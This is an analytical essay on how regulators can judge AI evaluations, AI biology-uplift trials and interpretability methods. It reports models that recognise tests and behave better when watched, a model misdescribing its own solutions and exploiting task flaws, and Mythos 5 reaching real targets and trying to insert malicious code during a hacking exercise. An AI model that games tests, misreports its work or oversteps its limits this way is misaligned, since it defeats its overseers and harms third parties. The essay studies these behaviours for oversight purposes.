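Monitoring models in real use could help narrow the evaluation gap that Bengio and colleagues describe. But methods for doing so were far less developed than tests before release, according to a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that Gasser and colleagues cite. Public benchmarks also miss some of the abilities that matter most to regulators. Caban cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions that found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or developing AI autonomously.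 Companies and governments test for some of these abilities privately.

### How much a clean result is worth

Suppose the test is valid, the evaluator has worked hard, and the trials resemble real use. If a model then completes 1,000 independent trials without doing anything harmful, the result still supports a much weaker conclusion than that the model is safe.

Let *q* be the probability that the model does something harmful in one trial. The probability of 1,000 clean trials in a row is then (1 − *q*)^1000. If *q* were 0.3 percent, this would be about 5 percent, so a model with that rate of failure would still get through the whole test about one time in 20. For any higher rate it would do so less often. Statisticians therefore call 0.3 percent the 95 percent upper bound. (A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the number of clean trials.)

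At a failure rate of 0.3 percent, 10 million uses of the model would produce about 30,000 failures. The true number may well be zero, but the test can't rule out anything below 30,000 at this level of confidence. To lower that bound to one expected failure in 10 million uses, the evaluator would need about 30 million trials without a failure. A regulator might tolerate 30,000 failures if they were bad advice about cover letters, but not if they were usable help with a weapon.

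The trials also have to be independent. If the evaluator wrote 50 scenarios and reworded each one 20 times, the 1,000 trials may contain little more information than 50 would. Fifty trials without a failure leave an upper bound of about 6 percent on the failure rate, or up to about 600,000 failures in 10 million uses.

This calculation is about how often a model fails. A regulator may instead want to know whether a model is dangerous at all. Suppose that 10 percent of models like this one are dangerous, and that a test passes 40 percent of the dangerous ones and 90 percent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous and 40 of those pass. The other 900 are safe and 810 of them pass. So 40 of the 850 models that pass are dangerous, which means that passing the test lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10 percent to 4.7 percent.

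Whether that is enough depends on the decision. The imaginary $1 billion law in the previous section was worth its cost if the probability of harm was above 5 percent. If a dangerous model is one that will cause the harm unless the government acts, the law would be worth its cost before the test, when the probability is 10 percent, but narrowly not worth it after the model passes, when the probability is 4.7 percent. If the test passed 50 percent of dangerous models instead of 40, the probability after a pass would be 5.8 percent and the law would still be worth its cost. The decision therefore depends on how often the test passes dangerous models, which nobody knows. Doctors can estimate how often a cancer test misses tumours by following up patients, but AI evaluators have very few known dangerous models to check their tests against.

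### Evaluation awareness

Both calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in the test as it will in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test, undermines this assumption. A model that detects signs of a test may behave better than usual, in which case the results overstate how well it will behave in use.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96 percent of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as people intend. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

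Because the model mentioned the possibility of a test in 96 percent of cases, a clean result is much harder to interpret. In 1,000 clean trials, it would leave that possibility unmentioned in only about 40. If only those 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 7 percent instead of 0.3 percent. More trials of the same kind would lower that bound very slowly. The model may not have behaved differently every time it mentioned a test, since it may have dismissed the possibility or carried on as it would have anyway.

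Even 40 may be too many, because a model can suspect that it is being tested without writing this down. Anthropic described an earlier model, Mythos 5, as having significant awareness of being tested that was "not always verbalized". The company looks for unwritten awareness by examining a model's internal states with interpretability tools. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses the results for Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the transcripts from one set of automated tests, a judge concluded that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. For Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model, the share was 36 percent. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The omission is serious because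 nobody can correct the test results for this effect without such an estimate.

One way to estimate how much awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour is to tell the model it is in a test and see what changes. peralice (2026) did this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a task that tempted a model to take a forbidden shortcut. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line announcing a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days, and the author calls it very tentative. The announcement was also far more obvious than the clues in a normal test.

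The same post shows how a low rate of apparent cheating can mislead. Fable 5.2 rarely seemed to cheat on almost every task in a set designed to tempt models into cheating. The author first thought the automated graders were wrong about the few cases they had caught, but found on a closer look that the model had been misdescribing its own solutions. The model also exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task that was not designed as a trap.

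Evaluators can respond by making tests more realistic. UK AISI built a simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company, and models mentioned that they might be in a test substantially less often there than in Petri, a testing tool from Anthropic. This is encouraging, although models may suspect a test without mentioning it. Expert evaluators can also disagree about why behavior has improved. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI both found newer models better behaved than Mythos 5, but disagreed about whether the cause was better training or awareness of being tested.

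### The measurement trap

Gasser and colleagues see evaluation awareness as part of a more general problem they call the measurement trap. When a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart observed this in monetary policy in 1975. Similarly, schools judged on exam results teach to the exam. Volkswagen's engineers went further and wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over.

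Gasser and colleagues argue that the trap is harder to escape with AI because no engineer has to plan the deception. Benchmarks feed into the reward that a model learns to maximise, so training itself can adapt the model to the test. They conclude that this pressure will make every metric less reliable over time. Better tests would help for a while, but the tests also need oversight.

As a remedy, they propose that regulators set a procedure for judging a system, including who takes part and what counts as evidence of harm, instead of a number that the system must reach. Regulators would use several measures and keep them separate, because a single combined score hides cases where a model gets safer in one respect and worse in another. An organization would have the main job of checking whether tests still measure what they used to, looking for warning signs such as scores that suddenly reach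 the maximum or gains that do not show up in real use. Every major evaluation framework would have a sunset clause, so that a benchmark would lapse unless someone validated it again.

The diagnosis is right about the incentives but too sweeping about how they work. A benchmark shapes a model's training directly only if the developer trains on it or on something similar. A secret government test of a finished model can't have influenced that model, though the developer may use the results when it trains the next one. A capable model might also recognise an artificial scenario without training on tests. Some tests will therefore stay useful longer than others, and secrecy can extend that time more than the essay suggests.

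Using several measures helps only if they fail for different reasons. In the example above, a model that passes one test has a 4.7 percent chance of being dangerous. If it also passes a second test with the same error rates, and the errors are independent, the chance falls to 2.1 percent. But if dangerous models pass both tests because they recognise both as tests, the second pass adds no evidence. Desai and colleagues give some reason to worry about this, since they found that benchmarks with a similar design sometimes agreed with each other more than benchmarks that claimed to measure the same thing. A regulator with five multiple-choice tests may therefore have much less evidence than the number of tests suggests.

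A body that checks AI tests needs other evidence to compare their results with. Volkswagen's deception came to light after researchers measured exhaust from its cars on the road. The equivalent for AI would be good data on what models do after release, but this is the scarcest kind of evidence. Such a body would therefore depend on monitoring and incident reports that mostly do not exist yet. Gasser and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they say that existing institutions aren't capable of this kind of oversight.

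A law might require a developer to pass a certain test before release, and a sunset clause might end that test with no replacement in place. The essay does not say whether the developer could then release the model untested or would have to wait, so a legislature that adopted the proposal would still have to decide who bears the burden of proof.

### Why a demonstrated ability counts for more

A model can hide an ability more easily than it can fake one. If an evaluator confirms that a model broke into a network, the model can break into that network under those conditions, whether or not it detected the test. A success can mislead if the model had the answer in its training data, cheated, or received more help than the evaluator realised, but the evaluator can look for these problems by reading the records of the run. It is much harder to check every way a model might have succeeded but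 didn't.

A good test of a dangerous ability therefore tends to produce few false alarms but may miss many dangerous models. The table shows the effect of different error rates, again assuming an initial 10 percent chance that the model is dangerous.

| Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 90% | 4.7% | 40% |
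| 40% | 99% | 4.3% | 87% |
| 80% | 99% | 8.2% | 69% |
| 5% | 90% | 0.6% | 51% |

In the second row, the evaluator has cut false alarms from 10 percent to 1 percent by checking every apparent success. A model that sets off an alarm is now very likely to be dangerous, but a pass is hardly stronger evidence of safety than before. The test in the third row misses four out of five dangerous models, so a pass is almost no evidence of safety, though an alarm is still strong evidence of danger. A pass is reassuring only in the last row, where the test misses very few dangerous models. Weak elicitation and evaluation awareness make such a test hard to build.

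Bad behaviour in a test is also informative, even when the model suspected it was being tested. In the summer of 2026, UK AISI gave Mythos 5 real internet access for a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it tried to get malicious code into real software.

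Such a result seems to count even if the model believed its victims were part of a simulation, since a model that wrongly decides its victims are imaginary can do as much damage as one that knows they are real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets weren't real, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

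Regulators can still learn a good deal from evaluations. One successful attack on a safeguard proves that the safeguard has a gap. If a model does badly at easy versions of a task despite strong elicitation, and there is no sign of sandbagging, that is fairly good evidence that it can't do the hard version. A comparison between two models can be useful if the tools, budgets and settings were the same and both models were about equally likely to suspect a test. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is the weakest evidence, and developers will most often have to rely on it if the law requires them to prove that their models are safe.

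Confirming that a model has an ability does not show whether people could use that ability to cause harm. A model may answer every question in a virology exam and still be of little help to a novice in a laboratory, so researchers have to test whether it helps novices do actual laboratory work.

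## What trials of biological risk have found

In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 did better than 94 percent of expert virologists on questions about fixing failed experiments in the virologists' own specialties. Luca Righetti cites this result in an essay for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The questions came from the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of practical laboratory problems. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the leading model got 43.8 percent of them right, compared with 22.1 percent for virologists.

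The result worried people because a beginner would normally need an expert to explain why an experiment had failed. But it didn't show that a beginner could use the model's help. Experts wrote the questions in technical language, and a beginner may not know what has gone wrong or how to describe it. The model also got more than half of the questions wrong, and a beginner would struggle to tell which answers were wrong. The virologists, who do this kind of work for a living, scored only 22 percent, so the score clearly measures something other than the ability to do the work.

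The relevant quantity for policy is uplift, which is how much more a beginner can do with the model than without it. To measure it, researchers need a comparison group, normally people who can use the internet but not AI, so that the difference between the groups reflects marginal risk, the risk added by the model.

The early comparisons involved only written work, and nobody had to carry out a plan. OpenAI tested 100 people and found that GPT-4 gave them at most a mild advantage over the internet in planning a biological threat, too small to be statistically significant. The research organisation RAND compared attack plans that teams wrote with and without a language model, and found no significant difference in how viable they were.

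### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran the largest trial so far of whether AI helps novices do real laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety filters switched off.

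The participants spent four hours a day for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They used materials that could not cause disease to work on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them the goal of each task but not how to reach it. Participants had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

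The main outcome, set in advance, was success in all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) succeeded in all three. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this good for the AI group about 76 percent of the time (P = 0.759).

| Task | AI plus internet | Internet only |
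|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring out tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring the amount of RNA in a sample | 10% | 7% |

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The difference closest to significance was in growing cells (P = 0.059), which the AI group also completed about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80 percent of the AI group completed that task, compared with 63 percent of the other group, a significant difference (P = 0.025).

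Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and more of the AI group than of the control group completed 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 22 separate tests would give, because anyone who reached a late step had already passed the earlier ones, so a lead at the start of a task tends to carry through the rest. In an analysis they chose after the trial, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95 percent range for that estimate runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes the possibility that AI gives no benefit.

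### How large an effect the trial rules out

The difference in the main outcome was −1.4 percentage points, but with so few people succeeding, the true effect could be quite different. The standard error of a difference between two proportions, which measures how much it would vary by chance from trial to trial, is roughly

√(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points.

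A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about −9 to +6 points. This approximation is unreliable when only nine people succeed, so Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small numbers and got −9.9 to +6.9 points. At the top of that range, AI would raise the success rate from 6.6 to 13.5 percent, roughly doubling it. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have had the higher success rate.

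The trial was this imprecise because the tasks were harder than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, and 75 people per group would have given them a 90 percent chance of detecting that difference. At the actual success rates, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. With the same statistical test, a trial would need about 350 people per group to have a 90 percent chance of detecting an increase from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

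But the trial did rule out very large effects, which many experts had expected. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a survey of 77 forecasters taken before the results were known. The median forecast was 12 percent success without AI and 27 percent with it, a gap of 15 points. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30 and 40 percent. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest, with 8 and 16 percent.

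Whether the trial settled the policy question therefore depends on how much uplift would lead a government to act. It settled the question for a government that would act only on a gain of 15 points, at least for novices using mid-2025 models under these conditions, but not for one that would act on a gain of 5 points. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much novice uplift is meaningful, and a larger trial could not create that consensus.

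Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely a human-caused outbreak was in 2028, counting only outbreaks that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

This is a modest change for a policymaker. Suppose such an outbreak would cost $1 trillion and a law would prevent a tenth of the risk. If the risk were 0.3 percent, the law would be worth up to $300 million for that year, and if it were 0.2 percent, up to $200 million. The trial would change the decision only if the law cost between $200 million and $300 million. A different result might have mattered more. When the forecasters imagined a later trial in which 25 percent succeeded with AI and 5 percent without,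 their median estimate of the risk was 0.7 percent, which would make the same law worth up to $700 million.

### Studies that found larger effects

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found much more uplift in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study in which novices worked only on computers. The participants tackled eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The share of right answers rose from about 5 percent among those with only the internet to a little over 17 percent among those with AI, or roughly three and a half times as high. The paper describes those with AI as 4.16 times as accurate (95 percent interval, 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio, which compares the groups' odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong).

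On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28 percent, compared with 5 percent for novices without it and 22 percent for experts. About 90 percent of those using AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, which the researchers had left on.

The effect is large, but the evidence has weaknesses. The results for six of the eight sets come from just ten people without a science background, who did all the written problems, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. Another 47 people with scientific and programming backgrounds did the longer coding tasks, usually one each. Some participants also had experience testing language models, unlike an ordinary novice.

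The AI models often did better alone than novices did with AI. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49 percent alone, while novices with AI scored 25 percent. On tasks like these, the study partly measures how well people pass on a model's answers, which makes it closer to a benchmark than to a laboratory trial.

A small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico did test laboratory work. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a human protein, a common procedure that takes about three days. On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If o1 made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in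 AI's favour about 26 percent of the time.

Participants who failed could try again after getting help from an expert. Counting these retries, four of the five people in the AI group succeeded. The control group's result is unclear because the paper reports one success and then one more, but gives a total of three.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should not rely on statistical significance at all, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and the studies will usually be too small. They would rather record in detail how people use AI and where they get stuck. Their pilot shows why this is useful. An earlier version of the AI tool, which could take in video and speech, kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. A developer can learn a lot from such details, but a regulator deciding whether a model is too dangerous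 to release also needs to know how much it helps, and a study of ten people can't provide a useful estimate of that.

### Why the results differ

The computer study and the Active Site trial used models of much the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the choice of models does not explain the gap between their results. But the tasks were very different. A novice at a computer can often copy a question into a chatbot and submit the answer. In a laboratory, the novice also has to notice that cells look unhealthy, keep equipment sterile and carry out many steps in a row without spoiling the work.

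Biologists call this practical know-how tacit knowledge, because people acquire it mainly by doing the work. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching a technique may teach it better than reading about it.

But tacit knowledge may be a weaker barrier than it seems. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers little protection. The Active Site trial partly supports this. Its designers expected beginners to struggle with growing human cells because the task relies on tacit knowledge, yet 55 percent of the internet group managed it, though only 12 percent of the group went on to produce the harmless virus.

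Bad advice from the models was another obstacle. Hong and colleagues found that the models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials for assembling DNA, the one task on which the AI group did worse. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis of the participants' conversations by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND. It confirmed that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, and found that models from 2026 were more accurate. If wrong answers were a large part of the problem, the trial's result may already be out of date. But the reanalysis tested only the models' advice, and better advice will not necessarily lead more novices to succeed.

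Participants may also have used the models poorly. About 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a model can comment on a photograph of an experiment. But those who used AI more did not do significantly better at growing cells, so using it more may not help. Participants could not ask anyone for help or study outside the sessions, so the trial may have understated what a determined person could do. The researchers also supplied a working laboratory and divided the process into separate tasks, which may have made the trial overstate what such a person could do.

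Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift figures from such different studies. They conclude that AI mainly helps with digital tasks rather than physical ones. Help with digital tasks can still raise a novice's chance of success. Suppose a novice has a 10 percent chance of producing a sound plan without AI and a 30 percent chance with it, and a 1 percent chance of carrying out such a plan either way. AI then triples the overall chance of success, from 0.1 to 0.3 percent. The physical barrier may also weaken as machines do more of the laboratory work. In three experiments that Chan and colleagues describe, code from an OpenAI model directed a laboratory robot to assemble DNA correctly.

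### Whether novices are the right people to study

One objection to all these studies is that they test the wrong people. Someone trained in biology knows what to ask, can spot a bad answer and already has the practical skills, so AI may help that person do something dangerous well before it helps a beginner. If so, a government that waits for uplift among novices would be warned too late. Some past attackers also had scientific training. The FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001, and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in science.

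The reply is that novices far outnumber trained biologists. Suppose a country has 1,000 untrained adults for every trained biologist, and the same tiny share of each group wants to cause mass death. The untrained group is then the greater threat unless a biologist's chance of success is more than 1,000 times as high. The biologist's chance may well be that much higher, since most novices have almost none. But with so many novices, a small absolute increase in their chance of success could matter a great deal, and the Active Site trial was too small to detect one.

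Researchers therefore need to study both groups, but uplift is harder to measure in experts. Righetti points out that experts are harder to recruit, and that success is harder to define in new research than in an established procedure. Experts also vary much more in what they can already do. One way to account for this variation is to have each expert complete two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order, and compare the results.

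In a 2026 trial by Anthropic that tested written work, biologists with PhDs did significantly better with AI than with the internet alone, although none of their plans was fully workable. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, and they want researchers to report uplift separately for each level of expertise.

### Trials and release schedules

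The results of even a well-designed trial may arrive too late for the decision they are meant to inform. Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, writes that AI companies typically have between a few days and a few weeks from the end of a model's training to its planned release. The trial took eight weeks, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Participants got access to GPT-5 partway through and to Claude Opus 4.1 only in the final week. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, about six months after the last session.

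More money alone would not solve this. The trial cost $1.9 million, which Righetti considers comparable to the cost of leading biology benchmarks. He estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, $2.9 million. People who could run such a study were scarcer than money, and the trial took four of them more than a year. Future trials should be quicker now that the methods exist, and adding another model costs relatively little once researchers have recruited the participants.

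Righetti proposes running large trials about every six months, while companies continue to test each new model on benchmarks. The trials would show whether benchmark scores are still useful for estimating real uplift. This division of labour is sensible, but he admits it works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't take back the copies people have downloaded. The proposal also fails if the potential harm between trials is too great to accept.

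Righetti also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed. Software that detects and blocks dangerous biology questions probably took teams of engineers months to develop. If a company starts only after a trial finds serious uplift, it will have to delay its next model or release it without adequate protection. Righetti suggests that companies decide beforehand which results would make a safeguard necessary. Anthropic has already cited uplift trials as one of its reasons for applying stricter safeguards to a model.

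Early safeguards have drawbacks too. Filters sometimes refuse legitimate scientific questions, and the work of building them may turn out to have been unnecessary. But developing and testing a filter is a much smaller burden than withholding a model, so a company or government needs much less evidence to justify a filter.

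## What interpretability can and cannot show

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations to find out why it behaved as it did, including whether it behaved well only because it suspected a test. Evaluations and uplift trials can't show this. How much the researchers would have to find depends on what a regulator wants to know.

Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan application and the applicant asks why. The answer has to accurately describe how the model reached that particular decision. If the bank says the reason was low income, someone can test this by raising the income on the form, leaving everything else unchanged, and running the model again.

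A regulator worried about catastrophes might instead ask whether a model has hidden aims, such as a tendency to sabotage safety research. An investigator would have to search a wide range of situations for something nobody can describe exactly in advance. But the investigator could establish that there is a problem with one well-confirmed finding, without understanding the rest of the model.

Proving that a dangerous mechanism is absent is much harder than proving that one is present, because any unexplained part of the model might contain one. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) describes this problem as largely unsolved, even for models whose weights anyone can download.

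### Probes

When a language model processes text, each of its layers represents each word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one concept in these numbers. To build a probe for false statements, a researcher might run the model on 1,000 true and 1,000 false sentences and record the activations *a* at one layer. The researcher then looks for weights *w* and a constant *b* that make *w* · *a* + *b* positive for most of the false sentences and negative for most of the true ones, and tests the probe on new sentences.

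If the probe works on the new sentences, the activations contain information that separates the two groups. But the model may not use that information, and the information may not be about falsehood. If most of the false sentences contained the word "not", the probe may have learned to detect "not". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) points out that probes find correlations rather than causes.

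Researchers can test whether a probe's direction *w* affects the model's behavior by adding a multiple of *w* to the activations while the model is running, which is known as steering. If the model uses this direction to represent falsehood, steering should make it treat true statements as false without making it worse at arithmetic. A probe that passes this test is good evidence that the model uses something like the concept in situations like those tested. Failing to find a concept with a probe shows only that this kind of classifier couldn't detect it at that layer.

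Even an accurate probe will raise many false alarms for every real one if the behaviour it detects is rare. Suppose a probe catches 95 percent of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest ones. If 100 answers in a million are deceptive, it will catch 95 of them and flag 9,999 honest ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 will be real. The probe is still useful because it narrows a million answers to about 10,000, which a slower and more expensive check can then examine. Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become a convert to probes, which he called simple and boring but effective.

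### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only a concept that someone thought to look for. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find concepts without choosing them in advance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) why researchers can't read the concepts off single neurons. A model stores more concepts than it has neurons, so most neurons respond to several unrelated things.

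A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts the activations *a* into a much longer list *f*, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list. If *â* is the rebuilt version, a common form of training minimises

‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ × Σ|*fᵢ*|.

The first term penalises a poor copy, and the second penalises using many entries at once. The constant λ sets the balance between them. Researchers call each entry a feature. They guess what a feature means by examining the passages that activate it most strongly, or by using another AI model to do so.

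Anthropic found more than 30 million features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. When it amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is good evidence that the feature is related to the bridge and affects what the model writes. An inactive feature labelled "deception" is much weaker evidence of honesty, because the label may be wrong or deception may involve other features that nobody has found. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be at most about 3 percent.

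Researchers can measure what an autoencoder misses by replacing the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and seeing how much worse the model performs. OpenAI researchers trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. Sharkey and colleagues report that, with the reconstructed activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The autoencoder therefore lost some of what makes GPT-4 better than a weaker model, though this doesn't mean it missed 90 percent of GPT-4's mechanisms, since the later stages of training bring only small improvements in prediction. A rare, dangerous ability could easily be in the part it lost.

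### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing proposes how a model gets from a question to an answer, which a list of features doesn't show. A researcher picks a prompt, estimates how strongly each feature affects later features and the final word, and discards the weak links. The remaining links form a proposed circuit. Amodei's example is a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin".

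The researcher can test this explanation by replacing the "Texas" feature with "California", which should change the answer to "Sacramento". If the answer stays "Austin", the model probably has another route to it, such as a direct association between Dallas and Austin. A broader test is to disable everything outside the circuit. If the whole model answers correctly 90 percent of the time and the circuit alone only 45 percent, the circuit reproduces half of the model's performance. Sharkey and colleagues note that circuits often score poorly on such tests.

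A circuit that passes these tests explains part of how the model handled certain prompts. If a researcher looks for a deceptive circuit and doesn't find one, the model may still use one on other prompts. Many studies examine only the next word a model predicts, as Orgad and colleagues observe, while an agent may write thousands of words before it does anything harmful.

### Why a tested explanation can still be wrong

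Nobody has a correct explanation of a large model to check interpretability methods against. The best substitute is to test an explanation by intervening on the model, but more than one explanation can pass. *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) cites work suggesting that several valid explanations may exist for the same behaviour.

Suppose the bank's model refuses a loan only when two internal signals, one for low income and one for a poor neighbourhood, are both on. Switching off either signal reverses the refusal, so an investigator who tests only the income signal will name it as the reason, while one who tests only the neighbourhood signal will suspect discrimination. Suppose instead that either signal is enough for a refusal and both are on. Switching off one leaves the refusal in place, so an investigator who tests them one at a time may conclude that neither contributed to it.

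The choice of method can also affect the result. A researcher can disable part of a model by setting its activations to zero or by replacing them with their average, and this choice may change which parts seem important. A larger autoencoder may split one feature into several. Two competent auditors could therefore examine the same model and report different findings.

Simple alternatives sometimes work as well as interpretability methods, or better. Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark called AxBench, on which ordinary prompting and further training often beat interpretability methods at controlling a language model's output. They complain that researchers tend to compare interpretability methods only with one another. A regulator should care how these methods compare with simpler ones, since there is little reason to require an expensive scan if reading the model's written reasoning would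 reveal the same problems.

Interpretability can be useful even when it is no more accurate than a behavioural test, provided the two fail in different cases. For example, a model might recognise a test and behave well, while a probe detects that recognition.

### The dispute over deception

Amodei argued in 2025 that many of the risks of AI come from developers not understanding how their models work. He considered outward behaviour unreliable evidence of deception, because a deceptive model would hide it, and compared relying on behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists. He wrote that researchers had no solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in real-world settings because they couldn't catch models "red-handed". They were left with theoretical arguments that some people found compelling and others laughable.

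Dario Amodei wanted an MRI scan for AI models that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of faults. He expected it within five to ten years, and Anthropic set a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. His main fear was that AI would advance faster than the tools for understanding it. He also said that Anthropic hoped to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability, which is a reason for some caution about his optimism.

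Nanda disagreed soon afterwards in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, though he had once held a similar view. He accepted that behaviour is weak evidence, but thought people who made this argument were holding interpretability to a lower standard. Its tools miss things too, and a capable model might learn to arrange its computations so that the tools can't read them. He also asked whether researchers would have to understand 90 percent of a model or 99.99 percent before they could rule out deception. He was more hopeful about demonstrating that a model is misaligned, and he wanted interpretability to be one imperfect safeguard among several. He made a large exception to his forecast for research done by many advanced AI systems, because he felt unable to predict what they might discover.

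A commenter on the post suggested a way to avoid having to prove absence. If researchers understood 99.9 percent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with anything deceptive in it. Nanda replied that the part they thought they understood might still hide something. Running only part of a model can also weaken it. GPT-4 became much weaker when, at just one point in the network, it ran on only what the autoencoder captured. Another commenter estimated that the best existing explanations account for 20 to 50 percent of the tiny parts of models that they cover.

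By December 2025, Nanda's team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards specific safety problems, trying simple methods first, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) drew on Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that researchers who try both to understand models and to improve a metric will end up pursuing only the metric. This is a real danger, but a team that seeks only understanding cannot easily tell whether it has achieved any.

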